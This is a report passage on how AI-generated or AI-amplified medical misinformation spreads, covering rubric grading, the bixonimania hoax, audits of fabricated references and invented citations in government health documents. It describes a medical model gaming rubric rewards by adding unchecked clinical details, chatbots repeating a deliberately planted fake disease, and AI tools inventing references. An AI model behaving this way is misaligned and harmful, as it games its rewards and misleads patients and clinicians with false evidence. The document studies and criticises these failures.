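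Rubric scores also influence how models behave, because developers use them as rewards in training. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Baichuan on its medical model, gives a score of 44.4 on the hard part of HealthBench, which it says is higher than GPT-5.2's. The developers write that their previous model, once it met the common criteria, added rarer clinical details that could earn more points, which increased the risk of hallucination. If no criterion checks those details, a wrong one doesn't lower the score, much like a wrong guess in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

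Baichuan responded by adding a second reward. To calculate it, a program splits each answer into claims and checks them against medical sources. To save time, the program reuses earlier results for similar claims. The developers acknowledge that the program can treat claims with slightly different doses as the same, and they added a step to reduce such errors.

### Targeted criteria and fact checks

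Better rubrics might catch more of these errors, and Farrow and colleagues provide some support for this. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false medical answers, they took detailed rubrics and removed the criteria for checking specific facts. Among the hardest pairs, the share in which both answers received the same score rose from 3.6% to 39%. Having physicians write such criteria is expensive. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, propose that models write them for each question from retrieved medical evidence.

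Telling the grader what kind of error to look for also helped, but more for some errors than others. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 error types into criteria and applied them to the altered HealthBench answers. The grader found 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but only 30.8% of the dosage errors and 16.7% of the threshold errors. A general instruction to look for wrong doses doesn't include the correct dose for the grader to check against.

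The 90.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because the grader apparently treated almost any named study as suspect. When the researchers replaced 30 of the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, the grader labeled 29 of the real ones fabricated. It also labeled eight of ten older real studies fabricated.

Searching for evidence worked better for doses. The researchers had GPT-4.1 split answers into claims, search Google for each one and decide whether the results supported it. They tried this on 380 pairs that HealthBench had scored equally, 36 of which contained a planted dosage error. The check flagged about 30 of the 36 errors, but it also flagged the original wording in 20 of those pairs. Nobody had verified o3's original answers, so some of those 20 flags may have been correct. A flag is a good reason to look at the label or ask a pharmacist, but it doesn't prove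 that the dose is wrong.

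## How does invented evidence circulate through the medical literature?

Checking a chatbot's answer against published sources works only if those sources are sound, and a false one is easy to plant. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, the Gothenburg researcher who invented the eye disease bixonimania, wanted to show her students how a loose mention on the web can end up as a diagnosis. In Scientific American's interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says few of them knew where a language model's training text comes from. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007. She therefore put mentions of the disease on web pages that such a crawler would reach.

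### Bixonimania, from blog post to retraction

She began with posts on the blogging site Medium and added two preprints a few weeks later. The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) gives dates for two of the chatbots' answers, which helps show which sources each chatbot could have used.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot calls bixonimania a rare condition |
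| 26 April 2024 | First preprint |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity says that one person in 90,000 has it |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper citing the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Copilot gave its answer almost two weeks before the first preprint went online, so the blog posts alone were enough to produce it. Copilot can search the web and most likely found the posts that way, because four weeks is very little time for a developer to collect new text, train a model on it and release the result. Osmanovic Thunström, however, stresses training data in explaining the answer. If Copilot did find the posts by searching, a chatbot may repeat a false medical page within days or weeks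 of someone planting it.

Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 equals about 90,000 people in a world population of 8.1 billion. That may be why some accounts of the hoax give 90,000 as the number of sufferers.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), contains obvious signs of fabrication after the summary. It describes a randomised trial in which participants spent up to twelve hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks. The methods section calls them "made-up individuals" and, later, "very made-up participants". The paper lists the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery" as its funder. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the lying loser".

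A specialist would also have noticed subtler mistakes. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The results single out people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the real scale runs from I to VI. Even the name is wrong for an eye condition, since "mania" is a psychiatric term. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the disease was invented.

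Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the chatbots' answers from Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to too much blue light and, according to The Star, advised seeing an eye doctor. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition.

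Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease and so contained a false premise, which models often accept. The answers to users who mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light are more worrying, because they introduced the disease to someone who had never heard of it. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, however, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

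The *Cureus* paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), was a real study of dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM), in 250 patients at a hospital in northern India. It found that patients with severe darkening spent more time at screens than those with mild darkening, 6.6 hours compared with 3.1. Its discussion of screen time includes the sentence "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint, with a working link. The invented disease therefore appeared next to a real finding that seemed to fit it.

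Osmanovic Thunström says that the mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. This is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after comparison.

The preprint *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) stayed online for 23 months before it was withdrawn for "fabricated and non-authentic content." After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. A chatbot that searches for bixonimania today can find news articles and an encyclopedia entry that call it a hoax, but it would find no such correction for a false disease or treatment that no journalist has written about.

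### Objections to the hoax, and its limits as evidence

Osmanovic Thunström says that her team talked to physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible, and pink eyelids were a fairly low-risk choice. Even so, people who asked chatbots about their eyes received false medical information without having agreed to take part in an experiment. The second preprint also stated that an ethics board had approved the trial and that the participants had consented. Readers of medical papers depend on such statements and can rarely check them.

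Osmanovic Thunström warns that others could use the method behind her hoax for malicious purposes. Someone using it to sell a useless treatment would leave out the jokes. But the stem cell study from Simon Fraser University found that chatbots already cite pages published by such sellers, so these sellers probably learned little from the hoax.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The quoted answers are examples rather than a sample, and the dated ones are from April 2024. Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so a search for the name could find only the planted pages. By contrast, a false claim about diabetes would appear among many thousands of genuine ones.

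### An audit of 97 million references

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models answering from memory, published a count of fabricated references with colleagues as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. They examined the openly licensed part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full-text papers. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the audit covered 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed ID and left out the remaining 23%.

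CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the checking worked:

1. A program looked up each reference's identifier in PubMed and Crossref and compared that record with the details printed in the paper.
2. It flagged references whose details did not match and passed them through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
3. It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
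4. If a title turned up with a different identifier, the researchers counted an error. If it turned up nowhere, they counted a fabricated reference.

The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The system was right about 91% of the references it flagged. If that rate holds for all 4,046, it flagged about 360 by mistake.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
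|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold. The widely quoted "12-fold" increase refers instead to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

Most affected papers contain only one or two fake references, but 246 have three or more. In a 2025 paper on ways of rerouting urine after surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked did not exist. All 18 fitted the narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and were dated 2023 or 2024. Two people were the core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. That pattern suggests a paper mill, a business that sells low-quality or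 fraudulent manuscripts.

Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused each fake. Paper mills and deliberate misconduct existed before chatbots, and the 2023 rate was above zero. Practical Neurology (2026) also notes that the researchers estimated the system's precision but not its recall, the share of all fakes that it finds. The count of four thousand is therefore closer to a minimum than to a total.

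Other researchers had reservations about the study. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that the letter left out considerable detail about its AI-assisted method. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it counts a fabricated reference that supports a paper's main conclusion the same as one in a passing remark. He considers inaccurate or biased citations of real work a bigger problem.

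### An estimate across four archives

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three preprint archives. They searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove items that were not academic works and to correct titles that software had misread, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

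Some real references always fail such a search, perhaps because the work is in an obscure journal or the printed title is garbled. The researchers therefore measured the rate of unmatched references before chatbots came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the excess above that rate as invented. If 0.5% of references had been unmatched in 2022 and 0.8% in 2025, they would have attributed the extra 0.3% to AI.

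| Archive | Main subjects | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central has a lower rate than arXiv or SSRN, but it is so large that it accounted for nearly two thirds of the August total.

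An excess over a baseline also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2022. For example, papers from 2025 cite recent work that databases may not have indexed yet, whereas databases have had years to index the references in older papers. Zhao and colleagues tested their estimates in several ways and got similar results. They also found higher rates in arXiv papers whose wording suggested AI use, which supports the link with chatbots but doesn't prove it for any one paper.

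The estimate could also be too low. A reference with a real title and invented authors counts as real. So does any title that Google Scholar shows in several papers' reference lists, which means a fake can go uncounted once enough people have copied it.

The researchers also found that in PubMed Central, last authors on papers with fake references, usually the senior researchers, had published 27.4% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. In arXiv, fake references that named a real researcher tended to name a prominent one, with 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in genuine references. A well-known name makes a fake reference look more credible. One reference in a Springer Nature journal listed Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, as an author of a nonexistent paper.

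Both studies date the steep rise to mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point to the usual 100 to 200 days between submission and publication as an explanation for the delay. But Zhao and colleagues found the same timing on preprint servers, where papers appear with little delay, so slow publishing can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the cause may be newer AI tools that search the web and assemble citations automatically. In tests, tools with search invent fewer references than models without it, so their use would have to have grown a lot to cause the rise. Gradual adoption of ordinary chatbots would also fit the dates.

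### Why the two figures for PubMed Central differ

Topaz and colleagues' total is about 0.004% of the references they checked. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is 0.27%, about 65 times as high.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million, openly licensed | 374,807, a 10% random sample |
| Period behind the rate | January 2023 to February 2026 | August 2025 |
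| References | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed ID | 19.2 million, with or without one |
| Counted as invented | Titles missing from all four databases | Unmatched titles above the earlier rate |
| Rate | 0.004% | 0.27% |

The gap is partly due to the period studied, which explains a factor of about three, because Topaz and colleagues' average includes 2023, when fake references were rare. In the last quarter of 2025, they found 51.3 fake references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that comes to 0.013% of references, so a twentyfold gap remains.

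The PubMed ID requirement probably explains much of the rest. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed ID, so a reference to it can enter the audit only if it has another paper's ID. Chatbots sometimes supply IDs, but few journals ask authors for them. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers or PubMed Central add most of the IDs later, using software that looks for a matching record. If so, the audit found mainly the fakes that the software had matched to the wrong paper, and most other fakes were among the 28.5 million references the audit excluded.

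The size of the gap makes this plausible. If 0.27% is right for the whole archive and the audit found every fake among references with a PubMed ID, about 1.1% of the references without one would have to be fake. That is high for published papers, but lower than the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for SSRN.

The remaining difference comes from the standard of proof. Topaz and colleagues removed doubtful cases one by one, which reduces false accusations but misses some fakes. Zhao and colleagues did not judge individual references, so they avoided losing fakes this way but may have counted real works that the databases lack. Checking each case suits an editor who needs to know which papers to correct. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true scale of the problem, though it depends heavily on a stable baseline.

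### From paper to guideline to patient

Most patients never read a journal article, but research reaches them through reviews, which summarise many studies, and guidelines, which often rely on reviews. Researchers have observed invented evidence at some steps on this route and only predicted it at others.

| Step | Observed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A false web page or preprint enters a chatbot's answers | Yes | Bixonimania |
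| A false preprint enters a peer-reviewed paper | Yes | Banchhor and colleagues |
| Fabricated references enter published papers | Yes | Both counts |
| Later papers repeat a fabricated reference | Yes, but how often is unclear | Zhao and colleagues' search of Google Scholar |
| Fabricated references enter review articles | Yes | Topaz and colleagues' audit |
| They enter systematic reviews and guidelines | Topaz says so, without a published count | Interviews and a press release |
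| They change a patient's treatment | Not in these studies | None |
| New models learn them in training and repeat them | Predicted, rarely seen so far | Topaz and colleagues' test of 26 models |

About 16.7 in every 10,000 review articles contained a fabricated reference, compared with 10.6 in every 10,000 papers of other types. This is worrying because busy doctors often read the review instead of the original studies. But many review articles are narrative summaries, in which the authors choose what to cite. A systematic review follows a fixed search of databases, where a nonexistent trial should not turn up. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of trials, has further protection because someone would also have to invent patients and outcomes for a fake trial to enter the calculation. A fake reference is more likely to get into the introduction or discussion of a systematic review or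 meta-analysis than into its main result.

In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says that some of the fabricated references already "appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care". He later said that further analysis was finding them in clinical guidelines too, according to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Without a published count, we can't tell how many guidelines are affected or whether any recommendation depended on a fabricated reference. Topaz was describing a risk rather than a known case when he told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that doctors "could be making decisions" based on studies that never existed.

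Retracted trials show that unreliable evidence can reach clinical guidelines through systematic reviews. Such trials had distorted the conclusions of 68 systematic reviews that supplied evidence for 157 guideline documents. Retracted trials are more dangerous than AI-fabricated evidence in one respect, because a meta-analysis can pool their numbers, but they are also easier to catch, because a careful reader can find the retraction notice.

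Zhao and colleagues expect a second loop, in which developers train new models on open-access papers and the models learn the fake references in them. Topaz and colleagues' test of 26 models is somewhat reassuring, because the models almost never reproduced fabricated references that were already in print. A fake that appears in only one paper is hard for a model to memorise. The risk would grow if later papers copied it, and Zhao and colleagues found a rising number of Google Scholar entries that other papers cite but that match no actual publication. These entries can also mislead an author who looks up a doubtful title, finds it listed and concludes that the paper exists.

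### What journals and preprint servers do

By the time of the audit, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the affected papers, leaving 98.4% unaddressed. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint (2026). Many publishers may not have known about the fakes, so the figure mainly shows how seldom journals discover them unaided, rather than how journals respond once told.

Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The true rate may be somewhat lower if some of those references were real works missing from the databases, since authors would have had no reason to delete them. Screening by preprint servers also has a limited effect. arXiv's moderators do not set out to check reference lists. The manuscripts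 they rejected had a much higher rate of invented references (2.2% in August 2025) than those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through.

A journal's standing offers only weak protection against invented references. Zhao and colleagues found markedly more of them in the lowest tenth of PubMed Central journals by scientific impact and markedly fewer in the highest tenth, but no steady trend in between. Topaz says they are concentrated in large open-access publishers, one of which had more than 14 times the rate of the most selective journals. He declined to name it because publishers differ in the number and type of papers they contribute.

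Some publishers have begun to act. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with worrying references back to their authors and usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small proportion of citations. PLOS said it was "exploring options" for screening across all its journals. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for unchecked AI output, including invented sources. Unlike a ban, screening can find invented sources before publication.

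Editors disagree about what to do with papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argued in a commentary in *The Lancet* that a paper with a hallucinated reference should face retraction, because authors are responsible for everything in it. They hope this would also make other authors check more carefully. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health thinks the decision should depend on what the reference supports. Topaz agrees, and would correct a paper with one or two incidental fake references but retract one whose conclusions rely on them.

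Resnik and Topaz's approach seems better suited to medicine, because retracting a sound trial over a fabricated reference in its introduction would remove real evidence about patients. However, an editor would have to read each paper, and with 91% of affected papers containing only one or two fakes, journals would have thousands of small corrections to make. Journals also can't always determine who is to blame. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution must investigate.

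Topaz and colleagues want publishers to verify references automatically before peer review and to screen the papers they have already published. They also want indexes such as PubMed to attach warnings to affected papers. A person would need to check each flagged reference, because at the audit's precision of 91%, about one flag in eleven would be wrong. A journal that rejected papers based on the flags alone would wrongly accuse some authors.

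Screening for nonexistent references would not have stopped the bixonimania citation, because the preprint existed. Zhao and colleagues' method would probably have matched its title, and Topaz and colleagues' audit would have skipped it if it had no PubMed ID. Cureus (2026) describes several rounds of rigorous review by editors, peer reviewers and advisers for every manuscript, but none of them stopped the citation. To detect the problem, someone had to open the preprint and read as far as the description of its made-up participants.

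## How does it enter health journalism and search summaries?

Google shows its AI Overviews without an editor reading each one, whereas medical journals have editors and reviewers who are supposed to read a paper before anyone relies on it. In January 2026 the Guardian asked health charities and specialists to assess some of these summaries, and they considered several dangerous.

### Google's summaries on liver tests and cancer

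A person who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests got a list of figures. The Guardian described "masses of numbers, little context", according to Gizmodo, and the summary did not account for the reader's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. A result that is normal for a man can be high for a woman, and laboratories also set their own ranges. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, added that people with serious liver disease can have normal test results. Someone with the disease could therefore conclude from the list that they were well and skip a follow-up appointment.

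Edwards (2026) reports in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws* that Google's summary on pancreatic cancer told patients to avoid high-fat foods, which is bad advice for most of them. People with this cancer often struggle to digest food and keep their weight up, so specialists usually want them to eat plenty of calories, including fat. A patient who followed Google's advice might become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. Another summary wrongly listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical changes, as a test for vaginal cancer.

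None of these errors involved an invented study. The liver figures may have been right for some laboratory and some patients, so their main fault was missing context. The diet advice and the information about the Pap test were wrong. Google replied that some of the Guardian's examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. This is a weak defence of the diet advice, because the links help only readers who open them.

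On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two exact searches, one for the normal range for liver blood tests and one for the normal range for liver function tests. Slightly different wording still produced a summary. Android Authority repeats Hebditch's example, "lft reference range", which uses the common abbreviation for a liver function test.

That gap seems to have closed within a day. According to Storyboard18, none of the reworded searches brought up an AI Overview several hours after the Guardian's report, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. When Gizmodo tried the two original searches two days later, it saw only short excerpts from ordinary web pages.

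Google said it acts under its policies and makes "broad improvements", but outsiders cannot tell from this what it changed beyond these searches. Removing summaries one query at a time protects people only from errors that somebody has already reported. A patient with an abnormal result might type the name of a single enzyme, paste in the number, or ask whether they should worry, and each is a separate search.

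### What has changed since January

Google has said that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or verify what they read. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory's report on the Guardian's tests, found that medical summaries first appeared without a warning. Readers saw one only if they clicked "Show more", and it was below the additional text.

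In March, Google confirmed that it had dropped "What People Suggest", a search feature that used AI to gather health tips from strangers online. The company had promoted it as an example of AI's potential to improve health around the world, according to KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*. But the feature was separate from AI Overviews, which Google later brought to more countries.

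Google's AI search summaries launched in France on 22 July 2026. In October, the French writer Tristan Mendès France tested searches for a book on Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. All 24 summaries recommended a book by Christian Perronne, a doctor who promotes a form of chronic Lyme disease that 24 learned societies reject. The Paris hospital system had removed Perronne as a head of department in 2020 over remarks it judged unworthy. Mendès France reports in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google* that none of the summaries included a warning about any of this, and that Google's text described the book as a major work. The book exists and Google described its subject correctly, so this was a failure to judge the source, as with bixonimania. Mendès France was looking for failures, so his result is weak evidence of how often ordinary health searches go wrong.

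Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports a broader figure than one for health searches alone: one in nine claims in the summaries that researchers analysed had no support in its sources. Agnoli and colleagues' estimate for health searches was far higher, at more than four in ten. The gap may exist because health questions are harder to answer from a few web pages, or because the two teams used different searches and different tests of support.

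Researchers can run these audits because anyone can type a question into Google, but they can't see what people did after reading the answers. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the company's platform and users have no way to report it. The liver summaries came down because a newspaper happened to show them to a relevant charity.

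### AI-written articles and doubtful experts

Some magazines and newspapers have published AI-written text containing false medical claims, despite having editors who can stop them. In February 2023, the American magazine *Men's Journal* ran an AI-generated article on low testosterone. The technology site Futurism showed it to Bradley Anawalt, an endocrinologist and hospital chief of medicine in Seattle, who found 18 errors. The magazine had told readers that its editorial team had reviewed and fact-checked the text. It rewrote much of the article after Futurism contacted it.

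The model used for that article is obsolete, but the same editorial failure could happen with any model. An editor without medical training would see fluent paragraphs on a familiar subject and have little reason to question any one sentence.

People with doubtful credentials can be quoted as experts even in articles that journalists write themselves. In 2025 Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, questioned the credentials of a psychologist whom many British outlets had quoted on health and relationships. It could not confirm that she was who she claimed to be, and several outlets removed her comments. Reporters often collect quotes by email through services that match them with experts, so a person with a chatbot can answer dozens of requests a day without speaking to anyone.

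An invented expert is harder to check than an invented paper because a person has no DOI to look up. A reporter can still call the university or professional register named in the email, but that takes a few minutes, which is a lot for someone writing several short articles a day.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025, a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic illness in children, known as the MAHA report after the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". Kennedy said the report rested on "gold-standard" science. A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, an article published by the non-profit news site NOTUS, identified seven cited sources that appeared not to exist.

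Its reporters, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto, used methods available to any reader with a few hours. One reference credited a study of teenagers' mental health during the pandemic to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist who studies that subject. It listed a real journal, *JAMA Pediatrics*, and a volume, issue and DOI. The DOI did not work, the issue contained no such article, and Keyes replied by email that neither she nor her colleagues had written it. A web search for the exact title of another paper, on steroid tablets for children with asthma, found only the MAHA report. Harold Farber, the lung specialist named as its first author, said he had not written the paper or ever worked with the other listed authors.

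The commission cited two more missing papers to support a passage on how drug advertising had increased prescriptions for children, and called them "broadly illustrative" of the trend. Neither appeared in the contents of the journal cited for it.

The reporters also wrote to researchers whose papers did exist. Joanne McKenzie, a biostatistician, had worked on a review that the commission cited as evidence that therapy alone works as well as or better than psychiatric drugs. Her team had compared antidepressants with each other and with placebo, but had not studied therapy. Mariana Figueiro's study of screens and sleep, which the commission cited in a passage about children, had tested college students. Both papers were real but did not support the commission's claims, so checking only for missing titles would not have caught either error.

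The Washington Post then reviewed all 522 of the MAHA report's footnotes and found direct evidence of AI use (*White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, reprinted in the Daily Herald). Some web addresses contained a citation marker that OpenAI's software adds to links. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once. Nearly half of the footnotes included a link, and at least 21 of those links, roughly one in twelve, were dead.

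The markers show that somebody used an OpenAI tool to gather sources. They don't prove that the tool invented the missing papers, since one marker was attached to a genuine New York Times article about baby formula. A chatbot is still the most likely origin, because the fakes combine real specialists, real journals and plausible titles, as chatbots' fabricated references usually do. The government has declined to name the report's writers (Dyer, 2025, *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*), so nobody outside can ask them.

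Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the report's substance. A health department spokesperson likewise described "minor citation and formatting errors". A formatting error is a missing page number or a broken link to a real paper. No formatting correction could have fixed the Keyes reference, because the study it cited did not exist.

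### How the commission's report changed

Officials began replacing the seven references within hours, and by the next day they had edited or replaced at least 18 citations. NOTUS contacted the researchers whose work officials had added. The corrections fixed only some of the problems, as three of the changes show.

| Claim | Original reference | Replacement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
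| Doctors overprescribe steroid tablets for mild childhood asthma | A nonexistent paper credited to Farber | Farber's real study | It covered one public insurance plan in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015 |
| Therapy works better than medication for children's mental health | A real review that compared only drugs | A real review led by Pim Cuijpers | It covered adults |
| School recess and physical education have declined since the 1970s | A reference with wrong details | A real 2009 study of recess | It compared classroom behaviour among 8- and 9-year-olds with and without daily recess |

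The commission softened the asthma claim by replacing the first version's figure, 25% to 40% of mild cases, with a reference to "evidence of overprescription". Farber still objected, because doctors also undertreat asthma and his Texas study could not represent the whole country. Cuijpers said his review found that therapy and medication together were better than either alone, a finding the revised report left out.

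Whoever made the changes seems to have kept the claims and searched for papers to support them, which would explain why the new references were real but often irrelevant. The revision replaced an obvious fault with a less visible one, since only a reader who opened the Cuijpers paper would notice that the patients were adults.

The government also stopped telling readers what it had changed. An earlier version of the file marked corrections to individual citations, but as reporters found more errors, officials removed those notes and kept editing. A reader who had downloaded the report could not tell which parts were out of date. David Michaels, an epidemiologist, told NOTUS that noting corrections is a basic practice at scientific journals. Reporters could reconstruct the changes only because an internet archive had saved several versions.

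Errors remained on 4 June, when Dyer's article appeared in *The BMJ*. The New York Times had by then found two more nonexistent papers, and the link to Cuijpers's review was dead. One passage blamed the DSM-5, a psychiatric manual published in 2013, for a 40-fold rise in children's diagnoses between 1994 and 2003. Someone with knowledge of psychiatry could catch that mistake without searching a database, which suggests that no such person had read the passage closely.

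Later that month Kennedy told a congressional hearing that the mistaken citations "were corrected within 24 hours" and that all the report's foundational assertions were accurate. The first statement is roughly true of the seven references NOTUS had listed, but not of the report as a whole. Replacing a reference also doesn't make the sentence that cites it accurate.

### Official health documents since then

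Another nonexistent study came to light on the day of the hearing. Lyn Redwood, a former leader of an anti-vaccine group, was due to address the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Her slides, which the CDC had posted online, cited a 2008 study of newborn rats as evidence that thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, has long-term effects on the brain.

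David Boulware, a professor of infectious diseases in Minnesota, thought the conclusion sounded remarkably strong and looked for the paper, but couldn't find it. Robert Berman, the scientist credited with it, told CNN that no such paper existed (Tirrell, *Presentation for CDC advisers appears to cite nonexistent study*). Berman had published a mouse study with a similar title that year, in a different journal. It found no effect on behaviours relevant to autism from thimerosal at the levels found in vaccines. The slides therefore credited Berman with a conclusion that his own data contradicted. The CDC replaced them the same day. The case doesn't prove that a chatbot was involved, since a person could also have misremembered Berman's paper.

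In a more expensive Canadian case, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte almost 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a 526-page health staffing plan, which it published in May 2025. The plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring in a province short of nurses and doctors. The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the plan's references did not exist or appeared not to.

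One reference supported the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. It named Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, as a co-author. MacLeod said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Another missing paper supported a claim that hiring locally is usually cheapest. Both claims may be true, but a government choosing between bonuses and recruitment drives would want to know how large the savings were, and no study had measured them.

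A third reference, on stress among respiratory therapists during the pandemic, linked to a real article on a different subject, as the mental health references invented by GPT-4o often did. The claim it was cited for was uncontroversial, and the fake reference probably did little damage beyond making the rest of the document harder to trust.

Deloitte said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. A recommendation can still be sound without one of its references if other evidence supports it, but the firm needs to show that evidence. The provincial government had earlier told The Independent that it was not prioritising a review of its AI policies. After the Deloitte findings, it promised a strict review, according to CTV News.

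The most consequential case so far involves grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services rewrote the grant conditions to require programmes to teach "body literacy", a loosely defined approach to understanding how the body works. The notices to applicants cited seven articles. A declaration filed in the lawsuit that followed said that two appeared to be invented and that three others had not appeared in the journals named, though articles with similar titles existed elsewhere. By this report's definitions, the first two were fabricated references and the other three were probably inaccurate ones.

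Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new conditions, which determined which programmes could get funding. He called the missing and unsupportive studies cited for them "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Such an order pauses a policy without deciding who wins the case (HealthDay, 2026). Cooper also based his decision on the conditions' vague terms and a lack of evidence for teaching only abstinence, among other reasons. The department had already cut tens of millions of dollars in grants before the plaintiffs sued.

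Some documents that people group with these cases have a different fault. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) includes a June 2025 report to Congress on Covid vaccines in the same pattern, but the problems it describes there are unpublished studies and studies that did not reach the conclusions the department claimed. People misrepresented research long before chatbots, and a rule against AI would not have prevented it.

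### Rules on paper and rules that somebody checks

Several of the organisations in these cases had already promised to be careful. *Men's Journal* said its editors had checked the facts, and Kennedy promised gold-standard science. Deloitte Canada had published advice earlier in 2025 on the guardrails companies need when they use generative AI. Readers could not tell from these statements who, if anyone, had opened the references.

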